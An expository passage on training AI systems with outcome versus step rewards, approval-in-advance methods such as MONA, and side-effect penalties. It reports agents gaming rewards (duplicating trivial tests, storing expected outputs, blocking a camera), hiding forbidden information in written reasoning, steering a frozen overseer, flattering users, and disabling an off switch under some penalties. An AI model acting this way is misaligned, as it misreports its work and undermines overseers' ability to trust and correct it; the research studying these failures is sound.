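The learner looks for a step reward r̂ whose sum along each trajectory comes as close as possible to the recorded total. It can then use r̂ to train a new policy π. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error in its estimate of that policy's return is at most a constant times

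H^(3/2) × √[C × ln(N/δ) / n]

N is the number of step rewards the learner considers, which must include the true one. Collecting four times as many trajectories halves this bound.

The coverage term, C, is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in some state to how often the recorded data include that action in that state. If the new policy relies on a step that the data rarely contain, C is large and the learner needs more data. If the data never contain the step, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

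Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, and the learner moves on to the same next state whichever option it takes. The recorded data come from choosing at random, and the new policy always takes the better option. That option is twice as common under the new policy as in the data, so C is 2. But the new policy's full sequence of 20 choices is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as common as in the data. Researchers had generally expected learning from totals to depend on this larger ratio. The theorem matters because its bound depends on C instead.

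Many trajectories pass through the same state, and they combine different beginnings with different endings. If a learner overrates an early step and underrates a later one, the two errors can cancel in the totals of all these trajectories only if they are nearly the same for every beginning. They would then nearly cancel in a new combination too, so a learner that predicts the totals well can't be far wrong about that combination.

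This reasoning works less well for a language model that writes one word at a time. Its state is all the text so far, so two solutions that differ in one word never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues note that the coverage term then becomes essentially the ratio for whole trajectories, which was a million in the example. Step feedback could also need far less data in other settings, because the data the theorem requires grows with the cube of the number of steps.

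The theorem also assumes that the recorded total is the sum of the true rewards for the steps. Suppose each valid step in the school problem is worth 1/3. The solution that cancels the 6s has two valid steps, so its true total is 2/3, but the answer key gives it 1. The theorem excludes such cases. If a system can raise its recorded score without doing anything valuable, more data only gives the learner a more precise estimate of the wrong reward. The theorem therefore doesn't address Stuhlmüller and Byun's worry about gaming.

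Jia and colleagues also studied a way to produce step rewards automatically. A program has the model finish the solution many times from just before a step and many times from just after it. The rise in the success rate is the step's advantage. They proved that using exact advantages as step rewards leads to the same best policy as the original reward.

These automatic rewards are still based on outcomes, so they contain the same errors. Suppose the model reaches the correct answer, 25%, in 60% of attempts after writing 16/64, and in every attempt after cancelling the 6s. The invalid cancellation then gets a high reward, an advantage of 0.4. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that a step can lead to a right answer without being correct.

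### Comparisons from 2026

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used both kinds of reward to train a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. Their step reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched those in a reference solution. They also tried mixtures of the two rewards and checked 45 solutions from some of the models for contradictions and unsupported jumps.

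| Reward | Right answers | Logically valid solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% steps, 90% final answer | 49.3% | Not reported |
| 50% steps, 50% final answer | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |

Rewarding steps alone produced the most correct answers but the fewest valid solutions. Palandye and colleagues credit it with more valid reasoning in their summary, but they measured the opposite. The model trained this way wrote long solutions that repeated steps and contradicted themselves. The number of steps differed from the reference by 6.5 on average, compared with 3.6 for the model rewarded only for final answers. Basing a small share of the reward on the final answer seems to have prevented most of these problems, although 45 solutions are too few to be sure.

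This step reward is closer to copying the reference solution than to checking whether each step is correct. A correct calculation earns nothing if it isn't in the reference. For example, halving both numbers in 16/64 wouldn't be rewarded if the reference divided them by 16. The reference's last calculation usually gives the answer, so the step reward also partly depends on the outcome.

Fan and colleagues asked whether a model could learn to check steps from outcome feedback alone. Their model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the whole solution is correct. It earns a reward of 1 if that prediction is right, and the step labels don't affect the reward.

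Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter version's score from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. A checker trained on the human step labels of Lightman and colleagues scored 56.5, but it was built on an older model, which probably explains part of the difference. In a fairer comparison using the same base model, the version trained on outcomes scored 77.7, and the version trained on step labels that a program had estimated from repeated attempts scored 61.7.

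Fan and colleagues explain this result with an inequality. Let Y be the true labels of the steps, D the correct verdict on the whole solution, Z the thoughts the model writes, and K what it has worked out before writing them. Then

I(Z; Y | K) ≥ H(D | K) − H(error) − H(D | Y, K)

The left side measures how much information the thoughts contain about which steps are valid. The first term on the right is the model's uncertainty about the verdict before it starts to write. The second is the uncertainty that corresponds to its final error rate. The third is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain given all the correct step labels.

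If both verdicts are equally likely at first, the first term is 1 bit. With an error rate of 5%, the second term is about 0.29 bits. If the third term is 0.1 bits, the thoughts must contain at least 0.61 bits of information about the steps.

The inequality also implies that the method should fail when the model can guess the verdict immediately, which makes the first term small, or when wrong steps often lead to right answers, which makes the third term large. Correct steps and correct answers usually go together in mathematics, but less often when an agent searches the web or uses other tools. Fan and colleagues found smaller gains on such tasks, with the same 4-billion-parameter model improving from 43.7% to 49.1% at finding an agent's first error.

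### When the model and its teacher differ in ability

When a learner is much weaker than its teacher, rewarding only final answers may provide too little feedback. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts has only a 15% chance of including a success. In the other 85% of groups, every attempt gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Rewarding steps can still distinguish an attempt that went wrong near the end from one that did so immediately.

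Palandye and colleagues suggest that small models benefit from step rewards for this reason. This can't fully explain their results, because their model already solved a third of the problems before training, so most of its groups of five attempts probably included at least one right answer.

A learner stronger than its teacher causes the opposite problem. The teacher has to understand a step to check it, and may mistake a correct step in an unfamiliar method for an error. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a reference solution even for school-level problems. They also describe computer chip layout. Engineers can measure a finished layout's area and power consumption and reward a program for improving them, but they would need detailed knowledge of how to lay out a chip to judge each of the program's decisions.

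Machines can take over some of the checking. Fan and colleagues' method doesn't need humans to label individual steps, although someone has to know which solutions are correct. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to supervise models that check proofs written in ordinary language. Lean can confirm a step that no person has understood, but someone or something must first express the step in formal terms, which is much harder for a business plan than for a proof.

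An answer key only partly avoids this problem. It lets a teacher recognise the right answer without following the reasoning, but somebody has to write the key, and a model that is better than its teachers will sometimes be right when the key is wrong. For example, if a physicist makes a sign error when writing the key to a research calculation, a model that gets the sign right will be marked wrong.

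When the answer key is wrong, the model loses reward for a correct answer, and training makes its correct reasoning less likely. Somebody has to examine the model's working to tell whether the mistake is in the key or the model's answer. Outcome supervision therefore also depends on people who can follow the steps, at least on problems hard enough for experts to get wrong.

### Reward hacking under both kinds of feedback

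Reward hacking makes the measured result misleading, whereas a side effect is damage that the target doesn't cover. It is hard to get a wrong answer past an answer key, but DeepSeek's coding rewards depended on a fixed set of tests, which a program could pass by storing the expected outputs instead of solving the problem.

The risk of reward hacking is greater when a learned model scores the result. For general questions with no answer key, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers to predict which one people would find more helpful. It used rewards of this kind for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. This reward model scored only the final part of each answer, not the reasoning before it, so learned reward models can be hacked whether they score outcomes or steps.

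Step rewards fail in other ways. A model can learn to write steps that look correct to the checker, or pad its solution with easy steps, as the model in Palandye and colleagues' experiment may have done. These failures are fairly easy to find, because anyone can read the bad steps. The failure is worse if feedback on the reasoning teaches a model to leave things out.

Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from taking shortcuts, such as storing the expected outputs of a test, and penalises it whenever its written reasoning mentions one. If the mentions became less frequent, the developer still wouldn't know whether the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

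Such a penalty differs from process supervision that checks whether each step is correct. The steps of a mathematics solution are part of the product, and a checker can test them directly, whereas a sentence in which a model mentions a shortcut is only evidence of what the model is doing. If training penalises the sentence, the model can avoid the penalty by changing the sentence and still taking the shortcut. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model's written reasoning does not necessarily represent its internal reasoning, especially where deception is possible.

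The same pressure could arise wherever a reward covers a model's reasoning. DeepSeek, for example, applied its safety reward to the whole response, including the reasoning, to catch harmful content. That could make the reasoning safer to show users but less useful for finding out what the model intends.

Uesato and colleagues still thought that feedback on individual actions could prevent one serious kind of reward hacking. Suppose an assistant works with the same person for months and is rewarded for that person's total satisfaction. It could get more reward by gradually making the person's preferences easier to satisfy. If the person instead rates each action on its own merits, a later change in their preferences does not affect the reward for the earlier action, so training does not encourage the assistant to cause that change. This works only if the rating does not depend on how the action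 turned out. The person then has to judge in advance whether an action is a good idea, which is harder than checking a line of arithmetic.

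## Approving actions in advance instead of rewarding results

With foresight approval, engineers train a learner to take actions that an overseer rates highly before the overseer sees their results. The learner doesn't have to do what its teacher would do, and it gets no extra reward when an action happens to turn out well. Christiano proposed such systems in 2014 and called them approval-directed agents. They can carry out long plans, but only through steps that look useful to the overseer.

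An approval-directed agent may learn to fool its overseer. Christiano's essay *Mimicry and meeting halfway* suggests that approval works best for weak systems, which are unlikely to fool anyone, and that copying works best for systems strong enough to imitate people well. Real systems are likely to be strong in some respects and weak in others, so a system might be able to manipulate its user but not imitate them. To address this, Christiano proposed giving the human demonstrator AI help or having them work in a way that the learner can copy.

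### Demonstrators who make themselves easier to copy

AI assistants can make a person's demonstrations better but harder for the learner to match. They can also help the person look for a method the learner is able to use. "Meeting halfway" makes this search part of the training.

Christiano describes it as a game with three players. Hugh is a person, Arthur is the AI system that is learning the task, and Eva is another AI system that tries to tell Hugh and Arthur apart.

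1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task, such as writing an explanation of a certain quality.
2. Eva looks at the two results and guesses which is Arthur's.
3. Eva scores 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, and Arthur scores the opposite.

Hugh must always complete the task, but he chooses a way of doing it that Eva is likely to mistake for Arthur's. Nobody tells Arthur what the task is. Arthur learns it because Hugh never fails and Eva can recognise failure, so she can tell that a failed attempt is Arthur's.

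Suppose the task is stacking blocks and Arthur has a slow gripper. Eva can identify Hugh by his fast stacking, so Hugh slows down. Arthur's best response is to stack slowly and build stacks that stand. Nobody has to decide beforehand that speed is unimportant. However, Hugh does have to understand how Eva tells them apart, which might require detailed feedback from Eva, explanations of Eva's guesses, or a model that people can inspect.

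The game can teach Arthur only what Christiano calls the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities. Suppose Eva sorts every way of doing a task into a set H, which it attributes to Hugh, and a set A, which it attributes to Arthur. The intersection can do the task if Eva cannot learn any sorting for which both of these statements are true:

- Hugh cannot learn to do the task in any of the ways in A.
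- Arthur cannot learn to do the task in any of the ways in H.

In Christiano's example, Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur can move only by crawling. Eva puts walking in H and crawling in A, and neither player can do what the other does. The intersection therefore includes no way to move. If both could also roll, Arthur could pass for Hugh by rolling when Eva put rolling in H, and Hugh could pass for Arthur by rolling when she put it in A. The game could then teach Arthur to roll across the room.

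The intersection also depends on which differences Eva can detect. Eva has to distinguish success from failure, but every other difference it notices, such as the speed of a roll, leaves Hugh and Arthur fewer ways to look alike. If Arthur were rewarded for the outcome instead, it could crawl.

Playing every round would take too much of Hugh's time, so Christiano proposes letting most of Arthur's actions go ahead unchecked. Now and then, the system pauses before an action takes effect. Hugh works out his own action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva tries to tell which is which. Arthur is scored before either action has consequences, so Arthur gains nothing by causing particular results. A catastrophic action that Eva could recognise would also identify Arthur, because Hugh would be very unlikely to choose one.

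The essay includes no experiments. Christiano expected that making full use of Arthur's abilities would require a further process that builds on the intersection, and he was unsure how often that would work.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned approval in advance into a reinforcement learning method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and tested it at Google DeepMind. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy that depends on at least two steps working together. For example, an agent might write easy tests for its own code and then write bad code that passes them.

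In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[v(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, and E[v(s′)] is the total reward the agent can expect to collect from the next state, s′, onwards. MONA replaces that second term with a rating:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can think as far ahead as they like, but must not base the approval on what the action led to. To train a neural network this way, engineers cut each recorded attempt into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and use a standard algorithm.

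In the code example, suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.1 for writing correct tests, then a reward for its code equal to the share of tests the code passes. The agent could write ten varied tests, of which its code would pass seven, or write one easy test ten times and pass every copy. Both sets of tests are correct, so the total reward is 0.8 with the varied tests and 1.1 with the easy ones, and ordinary reinforcement learning favours the easy ones. Under MONA, the agent gets 0.1 for writing either set, and the later reward for the code doesn't affect which tests it learns to write.

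Rewarding each step for correctness doesn't have this effect by itself. If training still credits earlier steps with rewards that arrive later, the agent learns to take steps that look good and also set up a high score.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues proved a theorem about this difference. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could get more reward by setting that thing directly. In a diagram of causes and effects, this is the case when a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action, through the thing in question, to a reward that counts in training. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the chain can be as long as the task:

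aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the action, sᵢ is the state it immediately affects, and rⱼ is a reward at some later step. These chains give the agent an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the chains stop at sᵢ. The agent has an incentive to control sᵢ, the immediate reward and the approval, but no later state or reward.

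The agent still has an incentive to control the approval, since it can gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The theorem also concerns the agent's incentives, not its behaviour. An agent might take the first step of a hack because that step happens to earn a high rating, or because of habits it acquired before this training, and then take the second when the opportunity arises.

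### Easy tests and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested the code example with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model wrote ten tests for a short programming problem, then wrote a program to solve it. A fixed copy of the model graded the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Gemini could already solve most such problems, so the researchers left it room to improve by telling it that it was a bad programmer. They trained it on 649 problems, held back another 500 for evaluation, and repeated the training ten times with each method, using the same rewards for both.

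After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions wrote better code, but the version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was already writing narrower tests. Its tests for a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of each word contained only single words and an empty string, while the MONA version's tests also included whole sentences.

By about 500 steps, the ordinary version was hacking openly. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA version called Python's sorting function. Each character of code reduced the reward by 0.002, so leaving out that function also gave the ordinary version an extra 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary version's programs often returned a fixed value whatever the input. The ordinary version earned more training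 reward, but the MONA version did better on thorough tests that neither had seen.

Another experiment used a simulated four-by-four grid in which an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move. The designers want it to push in one box, and a camera ends the attempt when it sees a box go in. The agent can earn more by first blocking the camera with one box, then pushing both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data that the MONA researchers released.

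| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also worked on an agent that had already learned the hack. The agent unlearned it and switched to the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as a new agent needed. This suggests that MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

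The approval in this experiment came from a program that already knew how to do the task properly, so the result shows what MONA can do with an almost perfect overseer. When Farquhar and colleagues made the overseer worse by adding random noise to its ratings, an agent that planned only one step ahead failed more often. Planning several steps ahead helped it finish the task, but planning too far ahead made it hack again. Even with a lot of noise, an agent that planned an intermediate number of steps ahead did well without hacking. With no approval at all, the agent had to plan further ahead to get anything done, though it hacked less than it did with very noisy approval.

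The researchers could find the safe distance because they could count the hacks. When a hack took more steps to set up, the AI could safely plan further ahead. A designer who doesn't know what the hack would be can't know how many steps it takes, and so would have to choose a cautious limit.

In a third environment, ordinary reinforcement learning taught a language model to hide forbidden information in its written reasoning, and MONA did not.

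### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on keeping observed results out of the ratings. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Basis for the rating | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Whether the action would help the overseer finish the task themselves | Rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be to the agent | Rules out plans whose value the overseer can't see |
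| A prediction by someone better informed, such as a prediction market | The forecasters may foresee a successful hack and rate it highly |
| The result when the overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulator | Allows any hack that works in the simulator |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in the real world | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

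The researchers tested an outcome-based rating in the environment with hidden reasoning. A frozen copy of the model finished each task, and its score became the approval for the learner's first step. The hack returned, even though training was still short-sighted and the learner could not coordinate with its own later steps. The learner found ways to write the first step that steered the frozen copy towards the higher score.

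Heath tried a more realistic overseer in the camera world. One network predicted how likely it was that an action came from an attempt that did the task as intended, and another predicted how likely it was that the action came from a hack. The approval was the first prediction minus the second. In the best run with this learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

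That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may have needed more practice. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence, because an agent that seldom pushes even one box into the hole is unlikely to complete the longer hack. The second network also needs examples labelled as hacks, whereas MONA is meant for situations in which nobody can recognise hacks.

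### What approval in advance costs

An agent trained with MONA doesn't learn good plans that its overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players took it for a blunder and recognised its strength only after the game. An overseer rating moves in advance would probably have marked it down. In Go, the designers reward exactly what they want, which is winning, so a winning move is good even if nobody understands it. When the reward is flawed, a high-scoring plan that nobody understands may be brilliant or a reward hack, and people may be unable to tell which.

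Approval in advance can still improve on copying. Suppose the approval equals the reward an expert would go on to collect after the learner's action. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the learner will do at least as well as the expert, because at each step it can choose the expert's action or a better one. If the approval instead reflects the reward the best possible policy would go on to collect, MONA finds an optimal policy.

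Both proofs assume that the learner can take the same actions as the policy behind the ratings. If a person rates a slow robot's moves by what a fast human hand could do next, the robot may choose a highly rated move that leaves it unable to finish the task. An overseer whose abilities differ from the learner's has to predict what the learner will be able to do.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the agent could still store the expected outputs. A chatbot can get a high rating by flattering its user in a single reply. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, which may severely restrict a very capable system.

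Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought those systems could do only limited harm and that developers should first improve their monitoring and correct hacks as they found them. They expected MONA to become useful when people could no longer rely on detecting hacks, or earlier where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. They also warned that training an agent against a weak monitor can produce hacks the monitor misses, much as a weak antibiotic can breed resistant bacteria.

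### Objections to approval in advance

According to one detailed critique, this kind of training does stop rewarding a system for the money, influence or computing power that its actions bring in, but the system may come to want such things anyway. The overseer thinks about the future when rating an action, so a model has to do the same to predict the rating. A model that cares about long-term results will then usually get good ratings, so training does little to remove that preference. The preference might cause trouble only in an unfamiliar situation where a single action could do irreversible harm, and a bad rating would come too late.

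Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA gives no guarantee against this, and recommend combining it with other methods. They argue that an agent is much less likely to find a harmful long-term plan that looks good if it has to do so by chance than if training searches for one. The disagreement is largely about whether the harmful goals of future systems would come from what training rewards or from preferences that were merely correlated with high rewards. MONA's three experiments don't address this, because the reward encouraged the hack in each one.

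According to the same critique, approval in advance would make capable systems far less useful. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This may be an excellent question, but an overseer who hasn't followed the project can't know that. Because the AI learns only from ratings, the overseer would have to rate this question above thousands of others that sound just as sensible but wouldn't help. That could mean redoing much of the project. Steps taken to gather information are particularly hard to rate, because their value depends so much on what the AI has already worked out.

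Overseers need ratings only during training, so they can put a lot of effort into each one. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a single rating could draw on a prediction market or an entire research project. The agent could also explain its proposal before receiving a rating. But explanations give it more opportunity to mislead, and according to the critique they are likely to drift towards manipulation, or even falsehood where the overseer can't check. One reply is that misleading a person about a single step should still be harder than misleading them about the result of several weeks' work.

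Other sceptics doubt that developers need a special method. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of individual replies already comes close to MONA. Developers can shorten the horizon if training over longer tasks causes problems they can see, and they will have little reason to accept a loss in performance to prevent problems they can't see. This is a good reason to doubt that companies would adopt MONA voluntarily, but it doesn't show that the invisible problems won't occur.

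### How well people and models judge plans in advance

How much performance an AI loses when its actions must be approved in advance depends on how well overseers can tell good plans from bad ones. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this judgement in *TASTE*, using proposals for AI safety research, where success is often hard to measure even afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

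Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

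On those pairs, they estimated that another experienced researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time. The estimate combines scores from different people, because often no other researcher had rated both proposals. In the 50 pairs where one had, agreement was 83%. Guessing would match the labels 50% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the lowest-scoring model about 41%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so general ability did not guarantee good judgement of proposals.

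Some of the models' errors came from focusing on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. The researchers' instructions, which the models also received, said not to do this. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. If such a model were the overseer in MONA, the learner could raise its ratings by echoing the question, which is a single-step hack.

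More effort might improve the ratings. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, although most of the other models gained little. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, far less than a serious funding decision would get.

*TASTE* also measures agreement among experts without checking whether they were right. Its labels record which proposal a researcher preferred, not which project produced better research. If experts shared a mistaken idea about what will work, they would agree with each other and still give a learner bad guidance.

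Models do much better when they can learn from results as they go. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, while a separate coding agent ran each experiment and reported the results. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt by a human expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison with *TASTE* is loose, because the models and problems differ and *TasteVal* has a measurable score. Under MONA, an agent could still read the results of one experiment before choosing the next, but the overseer would have to rate each experiment before its results came in.

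## Side effects of outcome targets and how to limit them

An overseer who rates plans in advance can give a low rating to one that would cause damage, but only if they foresee the damage. The outcome target doesn't help them foresee such side effects, because it specifies only some features of the world and leaves the rest unconstrained.

In the standard example of a side effect, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase stands in its way. If the reward depends only on where the box ends up, the robot has no reason to go around the vase. The paper's general point, quoted in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), is that an agent might cause "major disruptions of the broader environment" for even a tiny advantage in its task.

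Breaking the vase is a side effect rather than reward hacking, because the box actually reaches the other side. A robot would be hacking its reward if it covered the sensor that records the box's position. A better sensor might stop that, but no sensor on the box would protect the vase.

The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but would then have to think of everything else the robot might damage. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that there is far more to say about what a robot shouldn't do than about what it should. People easily forget to state these preferences because their surroundings already satisfy them.

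### Damage that people's own limits prevent

Suppose a person carries the box around a table with a vase on it. They go around because they can't walk through the table, but a robot that copies their route will also leave the vase undisturbed. A drone rewarded for delivering the box could fly over the table and blow the vase off. Nobody mentioned the vase because no route a person could take would have disturbed it.

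A teacher's limited speed can protect things in the same way. A technician who removes a computer virus by hand checks files one at a time and deletes few of them. A program can wipe a whole disk as easily as it deletes one file, so someone has to tell it to keep the other files. A learner that is weaker than its teacher can also cause damage the teacher didn't. A robot that can't lift the box may drag it and scratch the floor.

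### Penalties for changing the world

An impact penalty lowers the learner's reward when it changes the world, whether or not the designer thought of that particular change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward as

r(s, a) − β × d(s_new; s_base)

Here r is the reward for the task, s_new is the state after the action, and s_base is a baseline state. The function d measures how much the two states differ, and β sets how heavily that difference counts.

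Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase, so a strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid omelettes. With a suitable penalty weight β, the large reward for an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the small gain from walking through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

Choosing β means deciding how much damage to accept for a given result. Designers can also rank the task and the avoidance of side effects in order of priority. Saisubramanian and others put the assigned task first, so the agent reduces side effects only as far as it can without losing more than a fixed amount of performance. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) puts a limit on harm first, and the agent pursues its objective only within that limit.

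Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to get to other states:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s_base; x) − R(s_new; x), 0), summed over all states x

|S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps the trip takes. With γ set to 1, it is the best chance of ever getting there.

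Suppose a robot moves around a grid with two rows of three squares. It starts at the top left, its goal is at the top right, and a vase stands between them. This world has 11 states, because the robot can be on any of five squares while the vase is intact and on any of six once it is broken. The robot can reach all 11 states at first but only six after breaking the vase, so d is 5/11, or about 0.45.

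The table uses γ = 1, β = 10, and a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step.

| Route | Steps | Score without the penalty | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 2 | 48 | 43.5 |
| Around the vase | 4 | 46 | 46 |

Going around costs only two extra steps, so any β above 4.4 would protect the vase.

An older measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. Breaking one vase already brings the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred adds nothing to it. Krakovna and colleagues showed the problem in a gridworld where an agent had to push a box out of its way. The agent could not return to the exact starting state after any push, so the older measure penalized every push equally. The agent therefore took the shortest route, which left the box permanently stuck in a corner. Under relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer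 route and left the box where it could still be moved.

### Preserving the ability to earn other rewards

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), measures what rewards an agent could still earn, instead of what states it could still reach. The designer supplies some extra reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

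R is the reward for the task, ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to earn from extra reward i if it took action a now. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, like β in the earlier formula.

In the six-square world, suppose one extra reward gives 1 point for each step the vase is intact, and another gives 1 point for each step the robot is switched on. With a discount factor of 0.9, each is worth 10 points if the robot does nothing. Breaking the vase cuts the first to 1 point, for the current step. That is a loss of 9 points out of a total of 20, so with λ at 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 9/20, or 0.30. If the goal is worth 1 point, going through the vase scores 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 after discounting, and going around it scores 0.73.

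To reward an agent for leaving vases intact, a designer must already know that vases matter. Turner and colleagues avoided this requirement by generating the extra rewards at random, and found that as few as five could prevent a side effect in a gridworld. They attribute this to different goals depending on the same things. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the one its designer should have specified.

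A penalty that is too strong stops the agent from doing its task. Reaching the goal ended each of these trials, so the agent could no longer earn the extra rewards. With λ above 1, the agent never went to the goal.

Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while AUP also penalizes gains. When a person is about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch increases the reward the agent can go on to earn, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues tested versions of both measures that compared the agent's world with one in which it had never acted. With either measure, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses and left it alone when the penalty covered all changes. But penalizing gains also discourages changes that people would welcome.

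### What to compare the world with

| Baseline | The comparison | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent stops other people and processes from changing things (interference) |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work (offsetting) |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The penalty misses delayed damage, unless it also covers what happens later |

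Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change. With this baseline, agents trained with relative reachability or AUP took the dish off the belt, although doing so didn't help them reach their goal.

With the inaction baseline, the agent has no reason to stop the customer from eating the sushi, because the customer would also eat it if the agent did nothing. But suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would destroy it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. In the experiments, most versions of the penalty led the agent to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward and put the vase back on the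 belt.

Stepwise inaction removes this incentive because it penalizes the agent only once for moving the vase, when the agent earns the reward. With this baseline, agents using relative reachability or AUP avoided both interference and offsetting.

Comparing an action only with skipping it for one step may miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline also has the vase on the belt, so it breaks there too. Both papers deal with this by simulating two futures, one with the action and one without it, and having the agent do nothing afterwards in both.

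At Turner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996, a reward of 1 point per step is worth 250 points to an agent that stays on forever. Their simplest version of AUP penalised disabling the off switch by only 1 point before scaling, because an agent that did nothing could still disable it one step later. An agent using that version disabled the switch.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, so a penalty measured against doing nothing wouldn't discourage spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but the designer would need a different one for every task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related baseline, which Kosoy proposed for agents that can hand any decision to a person. It is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. Kosoy meant it for judging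 performance, not side effects, but a similar baseline for side effects would compare the car with one that stays on the road. It would be less useful for tasks that the person can't do.

### Options that matter only to people

Both penalties depend on what the agent can still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* notes that AUP protects "the agent's own options". If the agent and the people around it had the same abilities, protecting its options would often protect theirs too.

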